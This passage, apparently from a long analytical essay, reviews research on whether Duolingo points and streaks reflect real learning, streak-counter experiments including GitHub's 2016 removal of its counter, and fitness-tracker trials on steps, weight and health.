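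Loewen, Crowther and colleagues (2019), in *Mobile-assisted language learning*, tested the 34-hour figure on themselves. Eight graduate students and a professor, none of whom knew any Turkish, studied it on Duolingo for a seminar at Michigan State University. They averaged 29 hours and then took a test based on the final exam of the university's first-semester Turkish course. Their average score was 48 per cent, and only one reached the pass mark of 70. Most students in the course score 90 or more. The group did best in writing (57 per cent) and reading (55), and worst in listening (37) and speaking (33).

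The nine were experienced language learners with a class project to hand in, so a typical user might well do worse. But several had no particular interest in Turkish, and university students spend more than twice as long in class as these nine spent on the app. Loewen and colleagues also cite a study of primary school children who learned Spanish for 40 minutes a week, some with a teacher and some on Duolingo. After 12 weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in grammar or vocabulary. Per hour of study, the app may therefore compare quite well with a class, which is roughly what von Ahn argues.

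*The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo* (Sudina and Plonsky, 2023) gives the best picture of a regular user. The study isn't independent, because Duolingo paid for it and Plonsky had also worked on the study of finishers, but its results are much less flattering than that study's. In 2021, 787 people near the start of the Spanish or French course took a written and a spoken test. Those who opened the app at least twice a week for six months and then retook the tests received a $100 gift card. Of the original group, 427 qualified for the second round of tests, and the analysis included 287, a little over a third of those who began.

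These 287 learners used Duolingo consistently, on average completing a lesson on 155 of 180 days and spending 51 hours on the app. Their written scores rose from 28 to 32 per cent in French and from 27 to 32 in Spanish. Spoken scores rose from 12 to 17 per cent in French and from 27 to 30 in Spanish. Sudina and Plonsky suggest that the tests may have hidden real progress, either because they were too hard for beginners or because some learners didn't try very hard. But they also found that most learners were still on beginner material in the course. The study had no comparison group that didn't use Duolingo, so some of the gain may come from taking the same kind of test twice. The learners' average motivation score fell from 3.55 to 3.30 out of 5 over the six months, even though they practised nearly every day.

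### Speaking

Most people learn a language to talk to someone, and speaking is where the evidence for Duolingo is thinnest. The company tested the speaking of people who had finished its beginner material in Spanish and French, and reported that about half had reached at least A2, the elementary level on the European scale. Taylor found that the French results left out many of the people tested. Of the 173 who started the French test, 28 per cent got no score, apparently because the marking software could not make out what they were saying, and the company based its results on 102 people. If half of those 102 reached A2, counting the unscored speakers as having missed it would lower the share to about a third. The company's researchers acknowledged that including these people could have lowered the result.

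More recent work is more encouraging. *The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge* (Smith, Jiang and Peters, 2024) followed 48 people learning Spanish for three months. Two of its three authors work at Duolingo. After about 27 hours of study, the learners showed statistically significant improvement in every skill measured, including speaking and pronunciation. Tracking people over time makes the study more informative than another test of finishers. But "statistically significant" only means that a gain is too large to put down to luck, and beginners can improve a great deal and still be unable to hold a conversation. Duolingo also reports that beginners scored 90 per cent on a test of short spoken and written conversation after four to six weeks, so people do seem to learn the simple exchanges that come first.

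Learners now have an AI conversation partner, which Loewen's group did not have in 2016, so that group's speaking scores may understate what people gain today. Kittredge, Hopman and colleagues (2025) found in *Mobile language app learners' self-efficacy increases after using generative AI* that learners' belief in their own ability rose after such practice. Confidence probably matters a lot for speaking, since shy people avoid it, but a rise in confidence does not show that learners speak better.

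### How learners chase points

Duolingo's old discussion forums contain many accounts of practice that earned points but taught very little. For *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) collected 357 posts and 30,618 comments written between 2012 and 2021. They also interviewed 15 people who said they had misused the app's game elements. The researchers use "misuse" to mean becoming so fixated on these elements that they distract from learning.

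The simplest way to earn points is to repeat easy material. One user complained about people "farming" the first skill in a course over and over, and another called repeating stories one of the easiest ways to climb the leagues. Clare did much the same with Japanese on his holiday because he had come to care more about his leaderboard position than the language. Others cheated, including one interviewee who advanced in the Chinese course this way and then found that he got most answers wrong without cheating.

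Some users objected when Duolingo added lessons, because the new material delayed them in collecting all the rewards. This looks like value capture, since someone who mainly wants to learn the language would have little reason to object to extra lessons.

Hadi Mogavi and colleagues call a cause of misuse active if people accept that they chose it. Competitiveness came up most often. One person reached the Ruby League without caring what the lessons were about. Others were just playing. When annoyed learners asked why they didn't play Angry Birds instead, one replied that they were learning the language with another program and used Duolingo for fun. There seems to be nothing wrong with that. A few people wanted to challenge the system. One paid for a hacking tool after Duolingo changed its points rules and ignored several emails about the change.

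Passive causes push people into misuse, sometimes before they notice. The researchers' first example is "dark nudges", design techniques that steer people towards something unproductive or harmful. Each week Duolingo put learners into random groups of 30 and demoted those who scored too low. Someone learning the Japanese alphabet might compete against someone revising French grammar. One user fell out of the top league despite earning 800 points in a week. The app described a goal of 50 points a day as "extreme", but meeting it every day would have earned only 350 points, far too few to stay in that league.

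Another passive cause is compulsion. One user did lesson after lesson without taking notes or memorising anything, because finishing them was so satisfying. The last is herding, or copying what everybody else seems to be doing. An interviewee whose rivals had ten times as many points was sure they were all cheating, and decided to cheat "just once" to stay in the Diamond League.

Some of the harm went beyond wasted time. One person who wanted to learn rather than compete ended up practising for six or seven hours, until three in the morning, with a strained wrist and shoulder. Another user's brother abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak.

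These explanations are self-reported, and people who have cheated have an obvious reason to blame the leaderboard. The researchers also say their data can't show which causes lead to which harms. But the mismatch between 350 points and 800 doesn't depend on what people say about their motives.

About 21 per cent of the forum material contained complaints about misuse, but this figure doesn't measure the share of learners who misuse the app. The researchers found the posts by searching for 29 keywords. Some were neutral, such as "streak", but others, including "cheat", "misuse", "useless" and "harmful", would push the figure up. People who write on a forum are also unusual users, one angry person can write twenty comments, and many of the complaints were about somebody else's cheating. The figure could also be too low, because people who farm points happily or without noticing have nothing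 to complain about. The true rate could be well above or below 21 per cent.

### Do points and streaks track proficiency?

None of these studies compares people who started at the same level and practised for the same amount of time but had different streaks or points totals, so they can't show whether a streak or a points total indicates how good someone's Spanish is.

Loewen and colleagues come closest to testing whether points track learning. Among their nine learners, scores on a Turkish exam had a correlation of 0.78 with total points and 0.58 with hours of study (1 would be a perfect correlation). But people who study longer also earn more points, and the researchers did not separate the two. Points from new lessons tracked exam scores more closely (0.83) than points from review (0.62), though with nine people that difference could easily be chance. At the time, a lesson earned 10 points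 and a timed review up to 20, so the app may have given more points for the less useful activity.

Some of the nine also gamed the app. One planned a session around overtaking a classmate on the leaderboard. Another discovered how to copy and paste the translations, but stopped after deciding that making mistakes was the only way to learn from the app.

Sudina and Plonsky compared several kinds of activity with how much each learner improved, but they did not look at streaks or points. Measuring improvement instead of the final score partly accounts for where learners started.

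| Activity over six months | Correlation with spoken gains | Correlation with written gains |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a completed lesson | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Total minutes | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Lessons completed | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Level reviews (the last lesson of a level) | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Practice of skills already completed | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Stories completed | −0.02 | 0.07 |

All of these correlations are weak. Even at the strongest, 0.26, the number of lessons accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in written gains. The number of days with a lesson was barely related to improvement. It is the closest measure here to a streak, although 155 scattered days count the same as 155 in a row.

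Sudina and Plonsky also put lessons and minutes into one statistical model of written gains, to see what each predicted with the other held fixed. Lessons still predicted improvement, but minutes did not. In a similar model of spoken gains, with logins, lessons and level reviews, only the reviews predicted improvement. For people who already practise almost every day, what they do in the app therefore seems to matter more than how often they open it. Each model explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in gains, so I wouldn't put much weight on how these measures rank.

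Frequency may also matter more than it appears to, because nearly everyone in the study practised most days. The study therefore compared people who practised very often with people who practised slightly less often. When Sudina and Plonsky applied a standard correction for this, the correlation between logins and spoken gains rose from 0.14 to 0.46. If the corrected figure is right, it is decent support for getting people to come back often. But the correction assumes that logins vary three to four times as much among learners in general, and that the same straight-line relationship holds for people who rarely log in. The study can't confirm this because it included no such people.

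The last two rows of the table cover the point-farming tactics that forum users described, which were going back over completed skills and doing stories. Neither had a detectable relationship with improvement. One participant completed 13,346 stories in six months, or about 74 a day. Sudina and Plonsky don't explain this, but it seems very unlikely that the participant read that many stories to learn Spanish. A single extreme user can distort a correlation, so the result for stories is weak evidence about whether they help people who read them at a normal rate.

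Hadi Mogavi and colleagues interviewed 15 people chosen because they had misused Duolingo. The interviewees had earned an average of about 41,000 points each, but all rated themselves as beginners or elementary learners. This sample can't show how common that combination is, but it does suggest that people can earn many points and still know very little of the language.

### What Duolingo could test

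Duolingo is much better placed than any university to fill this gap. By early 2026 it had more than 10 million users with streaks of at least a year, according to PocketGamer.biz's *More than 10 million Duolingo users have a 365-day streak* (2026). It could test a random sample of them and compare people who began at the same level and studied for the same number of hours. The study would be cheap and interesting, but it would not settle whether streaks help, because more motivated people keep longer streaks and may also work harder in each lesson.

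An experiment would be more convincing. Duolingo could give some new learners the usual leaderboard, others no leaderboard, and others a version in which repeated lessons earn fewer and fewer points, as some forum users proposed. It would test everyone at the start and again after six months, paying people to take the second test even if they had deleted the app. The main comparison should be between the groups' average scores, including those of people who quit. It should not adjust for time spent, because leaderboards are supposed to work by getting people to practise more, and any extra learning that results should count in their favour. Duolingo could separately compare how much people learned per hour to see whether the extra practice was less effective.

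By the usual rule of thumb, about 6,300 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of one twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), roughly a seventh of the written gain that Sudina and Plonsky measured over six months. At $100 a person, two groups would cost about $1.3 million, compared with the $11.4 million that Duolingo set aside in a single quarter for its bonus on user growth. The company may have run a similar study privately. The tests it now gives at the end of each unit would be a cheaper source of scores, but they would miss learners who don't finish a unit, many of whom the studies of finishers also missed.

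## Streak counters: consumer experiments and GitHub's removal of its counter

More motivated people keep longer streaks, so it is hard to tell from an app's usage figures what effect the counter itself has. In *On or Off Track*, the marketing researchers Silverman and Barasch (2022) avoided this problem by varying what an app showed people about their behaviour while keeping the behaviour the same. They ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants, mostly using simulated apps for exercise, languages and games.

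### The same behaviour, logged differently

INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes an experiment in which everyone did four strength exercises in a row. The app logged all four for some participants but told the others that the fourth had not counted, though both groups knew they had done all four. Participants then chose between another strength exercise and a different type of exercise. About 66 per cent of those with an intact streak chose strength again, compared with 58 per cent of those with a broken one.

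Another experiment, described in UDaily's *How streaks motivate us*, varied the rule for what counted toward a streak. Some participants could keep a streak going with either of two games, while others had to stick to one. Among people who had played the same games, those whose streak was intact under their rule were much more motivated to continue.

Neither experiment shows whether people would be better off without a counter. In a third, which comes closer, participants answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian, and the app showed only some of them their recent record. Participants on a Portuguese streak were much more likely to continue with Portuguese if they could see the streak, while those who had broken one were less likely to if they could see the break. Because a visible count helps during a streak and does harm after a break, its overall effect over a year must depend partly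 on how often people miss a day.

Silverman and Barasch argue that both effects occur because people come to treat keeping the streak as a goal in its own right. For example, someone might start logging her runs because she wants to get fit. After three days the app shows that she has a streak, and keeping it becomes a second goal. If she then misses a day, she is barely less fit, but she has failed completely at the second goal.

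The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. If a broken streak feels like a personal failure, it should hurt more when people blame themselves than when they can blame the app, and it did. A chance to repair the streak should also help. In a gaming experiment, some people with broken streaks could repair them by playing a particular type of game again. More of them kept playing than did people without that chance, but fewer than people whose streak had never broken. Across the studies, almost half of participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to save or repair a streak.

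Alison Nicholson, a Duolingo user interviewed on Charles Schwab's podcast *Choiceology*, shows how the two goals can diverge. She moved to Spain knowing no Spanish and eventually finished the whole course, by which time her streak was well over 1,000 days. She kept practising on the app, largely because she could not bear to lose the streak. At the time of the interview she was thinking of stopping at 1,500 days, because she was learning nothing new and would do better chatting to people in her village. This isn't full value capture, since she still knew what she wanted from Spanish, but the streak determined how she spent her practice time.

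The experiments measured much smaller decisions than hers, usually what people did next in a short session. Barasch said in CU Boulder's *Broken Records* (2023) that people whose streak broke would switch to a new language instead of starting another streak in the old one. But someone learning Portuguese for an experiment loses nothing by switching to Hawaiian, unlike someone with Brazilian in-laws. The experiments also suggest that apps should avoid reminding people of a broken streak, but Duolingo's message about giving up on absent learners brought many of them back.

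### GitHub takes its counters away

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Until 19 May 2016, each user's profile showed the current run of consecutive days with a contribution and the longest run ever. GitHub removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change. They excluded bots, people with fewer than 100 commits (saved sets of code changes), and anyone whose location they could not infer. They needed locations because a streak depends on when midnight falls.

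Long streaks became much rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4 per cent of those that began in the first weeks of 2016 passed 100 days, compared with 2.0 per cent of those that began in the same weeks of 2017. The true effect may be larger, because some 2016 streaks were still short of 100 days when the counters disappeared. But the change affected only a small minority of developers. A typical streak lasted just over two days both before and after, and fewer than one in 150 lasted more than a week. The number of people with streaks of over 200 days did not drop immediately, so the most committed developers seem to have carried on without the display, at least for a while.

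Weekend work fell too, but only slightly. Among developers who had a streak of 20 days or more during the year measured, the weekend share of contributions fell from 24.3 to 24.0 per cent. Among all developers, it fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Moldon and colleagues also fitted a model to the weeks just around the change and estimated a drop of 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on how many weeks they included. They found no drop as large with the same model at any earlier date in 2016, but they found similar ones that autumn. Some developers probably started taking weekends off, but the yearly figures suggest that few did.

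The clearest sign of activity done for the counter is days with exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to keep a streak. After GitHub removed the counter, such days fell from 36 to 32 per cent of all days in streaks of 60 days or more. They were most common near the end of a streak, where their share fell from over 40 per cent to about 36 per cent. This looks like developers keeping a streak going with as little effort as possible. However, most of the single-contribution days remained. Some may have been ordinary quiet days, and the coloured calendar that GitHub kept on each profile still gave developers a reason to avoid gaps.

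Moldon and colleagues also studied about 1,600 developers who had signed up for challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Many abandoned their streaks within days of GitHub removing its counter. Of those who did reach 100 days, many stopped before day 105. This pattern continued after the counter was gone, which suggests that the counter was not the cause. The challenge itself had given people a number to aim for and a journal for tracking their progress. Stopping at 100 may also be sensible, because the challenge, unlike a streak counter, has an end, and people who finish it can take a day off and then go back to coding.

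The researchers suspect that people who log in to make one contribution for the sake of a streak rarely do good work, but they did not measure quality, and one contribution that fixes a serious bug might matter more than twenty trivial ones. They also did not find that people stopped programming. The developers in the sample made 48.6 million weekend contributions in the year after GitHub removed the counters, up from 45.3 million in the year before, although some of them had joined only after the removal. Many people on GitHub also program for a living, so they had reasons to continue that a hobbyist learning Japanese may not have.

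Streaks also clustered among friends, which Moldon and colleagues take as evidence of imitation. Before GitHub removed the counter, 39 per cent of developers who had ever had an eight-day streak were connected to someone else who had. A year later the figure was 27 per cent, partly because there were fewer such people to be connected to. A measure that adjusts for this barely changed for eight-day streaks but roughly halved for 32-day streaks, so if developers were copying each other, it was mostly those on long streaks.

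### Field studies since 2024

The best evidence on streaks and learning comes from Peru. In *Streaking to Success*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 60,000 primary school pupils who had used a mathematics app into four groups. The experiment ran for six weeks of their summer holiday, when the app offered 30 exercises a week. Three groups received a weekly reminder. One of these also received a message about their streak of completed exercise sets, and another received a message that encouraged them to do the exercises or congratulated them on finishing. The fourth group, the control, received no messages.

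| | No messages | Streak messages | Personalised reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who used the app at least once | 5.3% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Share of weeks in which those pupils used it | 31.7% | 41.1% | 38.6% |

Multiplying the two rows gives the average use per pupil, which roughly doubled with either kind of message, from about 1.7 to 3.4 per cent of weeks. Streak messages were better at getting pupils to return once they had started, but this may be partly because personalised reminders attracted more pupils who were only mildly interested. The researchers saw no sign that streak messages discouraged anyone.

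Pupils who received streak messages also scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group on a mathematics test at the end. This is a respectable gain for six weeks of notifications, and it supports the view that getting people to practise helps them learn. But only 1,503 of the 60,000 pupils took the test, and those who chose to take it may have differed between groups. A later version of the paper, *Streaks to Success?* (2025), reports that the differences between the streak group and the other message groups were not significant. The trial therefore gives some reason to send children messages about mathematics, but little reason to choose streaks as the subject.

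Experiments on pay find a stronger effect of consecutiveness itself. In a design described by Knowledge at Wharton, some people earned 1 cent for choosing to do a task, 2 cents for choosing to work again straight afterwards, and 3 cents for the next time in a row. They did more work than people paid a slightly higher flat rate. *New article in OBHDP (May 7th, 2025)*, from the journal that published the research, reports that this result held across six preregistered studies. Getting more work for less money might please an employer, but workers have less reason to welcome it.

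If an app's purpose is to build a habit, the habit should continue without the app's help. Fang, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Habit Formation in Pre-Meal Photo Capture*, tested this with 54 people who wanted to make a habit of photographing their meals before eating. After two weeks, the researchers withdrew the app's supports (prompts, reminders of past success and encouragement from other people) for a week, and participants kept taking photographs at broadly the same rate. This is encouraging, but a week is short, the participants were already motivated, and the supports did not include a streak counter.

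*Game Over?*, a study of a Latin American bank, found the opposite. The bank's app rewarded customers with points, raffles and prize wheels until a lapsed licence forced the bank to suspend them. The behaviours it had rewarded then declined, more so among newer customers, and the decline grew over time. Prizes are not streaks either, and few people aspire to use a banking app, so neither study shows what would happen to a language learner. The closest evidence is from GitHub, where long streaks became rarer after the counter was removed but most programmers kept programming.

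*The dark side of streaking* (Ingalls, Larade and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had run every day for at least 100 days before their streak ended. Some had run while injured to keep the streak going. One said he was "doing the minimum so that I could maintain the streak", which no longer made him any fitter. Several felt something like grief when their streak ended. Yet everyone who was physically able went on running regularly, and all of them still thought well of streaks. The researchers recruited them from a Facebook group for streak runners, where people who had given up running altogether would be hard to find. Most had started a new streak, so the interviews can't show that they would have kept running without one.

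### What a repaired streak records

Silverman and Barasch advise companies to let people repair streaks, to count weeks as well as days, and to let several activities count towards the same streak. They warn against making the rules so loose that no challenge remains. This is good advice for keeping people motivated, but their experiments also show that the motivation comes from what the log displays, even when it differs from what the person did. A company can therefore restore a streak's motivating effect without the user doing any of the activity.

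Suppose a learner has a 200-day streak that includes 20 days covered by freezes. The freezes may well be why she didn't give up, but the counter shows 200 though she practised on only 180 days. Barasch made a similar point in comments to CU Boulder about apps that sell streak repairs or give them to users who watch an advertisement. She calls the result "a digital badge that is entirely inconsequential", which seems too strong if the badge keeps somebody practising.

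The way people repair a broken streak affects whether they do more of the activity. In Silverman and Barasch's gaming experiment, they repaired it by playing again. Duolingo now lets learners make up a missed day with extra lessons, which gives them practice they wouldn't get by paying or watching an advertisement. Selling repairs also gives a company a financial interest in how much its users dread losing a streak, and the experiments suggest that they dread it most when they blame themselves.

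Apps could keep much of the flexibility and still report practice accurately. They could count consecutive weeks with at least five days of practice, which would allow for illness and rest. They could also display "180 of the last 200 days", or a calendar like GitHub's that shows the gaps. Or they could count the total number of days on which someone practised, which a missed day wouldn't reset.

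It is an open question whether a running total motivates people as well as a streak does. A University of Pennsylvania trial set out to answer it. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial enrolled 7,004 adults in a 30-day health programme and showed them either their consecutive days or their total days of completed lessons. It finished in January 2026, and the entry lists no results. The main outcome is the number of lessons people completed. Each lesson consists of two multiple-choice questions and counts as complete even if the answers are wrong.

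## Fitness trackers: step counts, points and health

Fitness trackers are wristbands, watches and phone apps that record movement, which is much closer to what their users want than Duolingo's points are to knowing Spanish. People can finish a language lesson without learning anything, but someone who walks an extra mile only to reach a round number on her Fitbit has still exercised.

App use, counted activity and health are easy to confuse. App use is how often someone opens the app or looks at the watch. Counted activity is whatever the device records, usually steps. Health covers what people hope the steps will bring, such as a stronger heart or a lower weight. Someone could check their step count thirty times on a day they spend in a chair. Fitness could also improve while the step count falls, for example if someone replaces a daily walk with a swim.

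### Trackers and walking

A great deal of evidence shows that fitness trackers, which can cost as little as $30, get people to walk more. *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health* (Ferguson, Olds and colleagues, 2022) combined 39 earlier reviews covering almost 164,000 people. Overall, people with trackers walked about 1,800 more steps a day than people without them and lost about a kilogram.

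The figure is probably too high for modern watches and wristbands, because it also includes simple pedometers. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of consumer trackers alone found a gain of 951 steps, while two meta-analyses of pedometers found gains of 1,822 and 2,491. A plain pedometer is unlikely to be twice as effective as a smartwatch, so the studies probably also differed in who took part or how much coaching they got. The gain also shrinks with time. In one of the reviews, it was 1,127 steps a day after four to six months, but only 494 over periods of up to four years.

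Ferguson and colleagues gave 34 of the 39 reviews their lowest rating, "critically low confidence", though many of the most common faults were in reporting, such as not listing excluded studies. The three best-rated reviews found effects of about the same size as the rest. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, a review of trials with older people who had health conditions, found a similar short-term gain of 1,671 steps a day across 37 trials. The review rated the size of this effect as very uncertain, mainly because results varied so much between trials. Only three trials followed people for longer, and their combined result was consistent with anything from a loss of about 960 steps to a gain of about 3,060.

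### A year-long walking game

BE ACTIVE, one of the largest and longest trials of its kind, tested whether adding a game, money or both to a fitness tracker increases physical activity. *Effect of Gamification, Financial Incentives, or Both to Increase Physical Activity* (2024) reports results for 1,062 adults who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Their average age was 67, and they started at about 5,000 steps a day. Each chose a goal of 33, 40 or 50 per cent more steps, or at least 1,500 more, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four groups. The control group wore the tracker and got a daily text message with the previous day's step count.

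The American College of Cardiology's *Incentives Prompt Increased Daily Walking in Patients at Risk for Heart Disease* (2024) describes the rules of the game. Players began each week with 70 points and lost 10 for every day they missed their goal. Those who ended the week with more than 40 points moved up a level, and those with fewer than 40 moved down. A second group had money at stake instead of points, starting each week with $14 in a virtual account and losing $2 for each missed day. A third group had both. The points and the money both rely on loss aversion, as Duolingo's streak does.

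After a year, the researchers stopped the points and payments but kept counting steps for another six months. The changes from each group's starting level come from PACE-CME's *Gamification and financial incentives increase physical activity in patients at risk* (2024). The leads over the control group are the trial's adjusted estimates.

| Group | Change in daily steps, 12 months | Lead over control | Change in daily steps, 18 months | Lead over control |
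|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | +1,418 | | +1,245 | |
| Points | +1,954 | 538 | +1,708 | 460 |
| Money | +1,915 | 492 | +1,576 | 328 |
| Points and money | +2,297 | 868 | +1,831 | 576 |

Points worked about as well as money, which could make such programmes cheaper to run. But the control group's gain was more than twice as large as any extra gain from points. PACE-CME suggests that setting a goal and getting daily messages may be enough to make people walk more. That is plausible, but every group had a tracker and a goal, so the trial can't show how much they contributed. The study also admitted only people who averaged fewer than 7,500 steps a day during a two-week trial period. Some of them were presumably walking less than usual in those two weeks and would have walked more afterwards anyway.

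Six months after the game ended, the points group still had 85 per cent of its lead, or 460 steps. This narrowly missed the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers used to correct for making several comparisons, but that doesn't mean the lead had disappeared. Only the group with both points and money met the threshold. A bigger limitation is that everyone kept wearing the tracker and getting the daily text, so the trial doesn't show what happens when people stop counting their steps.

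Other trials of walking games are less encouraging. In *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, a trial with overweight American veterans, the game made no significant difference unless it was combined with financial incentives. The combination added about 1,200 steps a day, but the difference fell to 564 afterwards and was no longer significant. *Community activity intervention reduced sitting time and improved population physical activity levels* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which games raised physical activity by 0.42 standard deviations, but the effect was 0.15 about 14 weeks after the games ended.

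*Effect of a Digital Health Physical Activity Program Integrating Gamification* found more lasting gains in a trial of Kiplin, a programme of walking games for people with obesity. Players took 1,092 more steps a day during the three-month programme than before it, and 834 more during the follow-up. However, the trial began with only 50 people and had lost half of them by the end.

### Room for rest days

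Unlike language learners, people who exercise sometimes need to stop for their own good. Some of the streak runners Ingalls and colleagues interviewed had run while injured.

BE ACTIVE's points game was more forgiving than a streak. A player who missed two days in a week would finish with 50 points and still move up a level. If she spent the whole week in bed with flu, she would drop a level and start the next week with a fresh 70 points, whereas a streak would have gone back to zero after the first day. This difference matters because Silverman and Barasch found that people lose motivation once they see that a streak has broken. Under the payment scheme, however, a player with flu lost $2 for every day she stayed in bed, just as she would have if she had been lazy.

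The game allowed players some missed days whatever the reason, which makes this allowance easy to build. It works for a cold or a sore knee, but a player with a stress fracture may need weeks off, and under these rules that player would drop a level every week she followed her doctor's advice.

### Do more steps mean better health?

BE ACTIVE did not measure whether anyone became healthier. Alexander Fanaroff, its lead author, told the American College of Cardiology that an increase of this size would mean a 6 per cent lower risk of death from any cause. He based this on observational studies, which compare people who already walk different amounts. Healthy people find walking easier, so some of the difference in risk probably reflects the health they started with. Fanaroff also said that the goal of 10,000 steps a day has no scientific basis, and that studies show the risk of death from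 heart disease is lower with more steps, up to about 7,500 a day. Another thousand steps may therefore do little for the heart of someone who already walks 10,000.

Ferguson and colleagues found that the evidence for fitness trackers was weaker for outcomes less directly related to step counts. Trackers clearly increased walking. They also seemed to improve fitness a little, and three of five meta-analyses found a small drop in systolic blood pressure. But there was little sign of an effect on cholesterol or quality of life, and none of the reviews that looked at blood glucose found a significant improvement.

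Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of behavioural economics‐based financial incentives and social feedback on glycaemic control*, measured both steps and blood sugar. They recruited 99 adults in Hong Kong recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Participants in two groups each received HK$1,000 (US$128) at the start and lost HK$40 for each week they missed their step target. Those in one of these groups also received weekly figures on how many other participants had met their targets, and each chose a friend or relative to receive their results.

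After six months, the two groups were walking 1,283 and 1,545 more steps a day than the control group. Their blood sugar, weight and cholesterol had not improved significantly more than the control group's. Three months after the payments stopped, most of the extra walking had disappeared.

The researchers had planned for 261 participants but ended up with far fewer because of the pandemic and a change in treatment guidelines. They had hoped for a fall of 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. That looks unlikely, because even the favourable end of their margin of error is a fall of only about 0.3 points. A smaller benefit is still possible, and the trial may have been too small to detect it.

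The participants may also have had little to gain from extra walking. They already averaged about 10,000 steps a day, the highest target the researchers set, so many could keep the money by carrying on as before. Nearly two thirds were taking diabetes medication. The same extra steps might do more for someone who barely walks.

### The IDEA trial

In one well-known trial, the group with wearables did worse than the group without. *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention* (Jakicic, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, a two-year weight-loss programme called IDEA that recruited 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35. For the first six months, everyone had the same low-calorie diet, exercise targets and weekly group sessions, and kept a diary of their food and exercise.

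After that, both groups got monthly phone calls and regular text messages, and met once a month. The standard group started recording food and exercise on a website. The other group got armbands that recorded their activity automatically and software for logging their food. At the end of two years, the standard group had lost an average of 5.9 kg, and the armband group had lost 3.5 kg.

Both groups in the IDEA trial tracked their exercise, one by typing it in and the other with an armband that recorded it automatically. The result therefore doesn't show that tracking is bad for weight loss, as people sometimes assume. Entering exercise by hand may help because it is a nuisance and makes people admit that they didn't go to the gym. This would also help explain why IDEA's results differ so much from those in Ferguson and colleagues' review, which mostly covered studies comparing people with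 and without a tracker. Two of the meta-analyses cited in the review found that consumer trackers led to a weight loss of 1.5 to 1.7 kg.

Jakicic suggested other explanations in a Time magazine article, *Your Wearable Won't Help You Lose Weight* (Sifferlin, 2016). People who saw that they had been active might have felt entitled to eat more. Others might have given up when they saw on the armband how far they were from their goal. He also pointed to studies in which people got bored with trackers after a few months.

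The trial's data can't show which of these is right. The two groups did not differ significantly in diet, physical activity, fitness or body fat, but people with armbands may still have eaten more. By the usual rule of thumb, eating an extra 35 calories a day for 18 months, less than half a slice of bread each day, is enough to explain a difference of 2.4 kg. A questionnaire about the past month's meals would not detect an increase that small.

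The armband may also not have caused the whole difference. At six months, before anyone had an armband, the standard group had lost 9.4 per cent of its weight and the armband group 8.4 per cent. The armband can't have caused this gap, which was small enough to be chance. Both groups then regained weight, the armband group faster, and by two years their losses had shrunk to 6.4 and 3.6 per cent respectively. A quarter of participants missed the final weigh-in, and only 191 of the 237 people in the armband group ever received an armband. The device was an early model that few people would choose today.

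The original hypothesis, that the armband would help people lose about 2.3 kg more, still fails. A company selling the armband could have pointed to plenty of recorded exercise while its customers regained weight.

### Counting can spoil the fun

Tracking may also change how people feel about exercise. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments by Jordan Etkin, a professor there. In one, 95 students recorded their thoughts about walking over a day. Some could choose to wear a pedometer, and nearly all of them did. The others wore one with its display taped over, supposedly to test its comfort. Students who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed it less.

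Etkin then ran a similar experiment in which some students could choose whether to check their steps. Seventy-one per cent said they checked regularly anyway. Again, those who could see their steps walked further and enjoyed it less, and were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

Other activities gave similar results. Students who knew how many shapes they had coloured in completed more shapes, but coloured less creatively. Etkin also looked at later reading in two experiments. In one, people who had seen a page count while reading for eight minutes read less in the next two minutes, when they no longer had the count. In the other, people who could check how much they had read got through more pages but were less likely to keep reading when they had the choice.

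However, when Etkin told people beforehand that the reading was useful and educational, a page count did not reduce their enjoyment. If walking works the same way, tracking may do little to reduce the enjoyment of a heart patient who walks because her doctor told her to. The risk would be greater for people who already walk for pleasure or hope to. A new runner who spends her first months looking at her pace may be slower to notice the pleasures that won Katsafanas over.

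But the experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, and habits take much longer to form. Tracking might be dull at first and still help someone come to enjoy running. BE ACTIVE's participants were still walking more after 18 months, but they had a step count throughout. The trial's published results don't include whether they enjoyed walking.

### Why people stop

A company that believed its tracker made people healthier might reasonably try to keep them using it, but people stop for very different reasons. In *I'll Be Back*, Lin, Althoff and Leskovec (2018) studied 31 months of data from 1.3 million users of Argus, an app for logging exercise, sleep, weight and drinks. They looked only at what people chose to log, excluding the steps the phone counted automatically. They divided each person's use into active periods separated by gaps of more than 30 days.

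The first period of use lasted 24 days on average. The gap after it averaged 114 days, long enough for most companies to have counted the person as a lost user. When people came back, they logged about as much activity, and as many kinds, as when they first joined.

Lin and colleagues report that 76 per cent of users came back after such a gap and 59 per cent did so at least twice. However, these figures leave out anyone whose first and last entries were no more than 30 days apart, including everyone who tried the app for a fortnight and never returned. The users they do include must have averaged at least 2.35 active periods, but the average for all users was only 1.7. This means that at most around 40 per cent of all users can have come back, which is still a lot of people for a company to count as lost.

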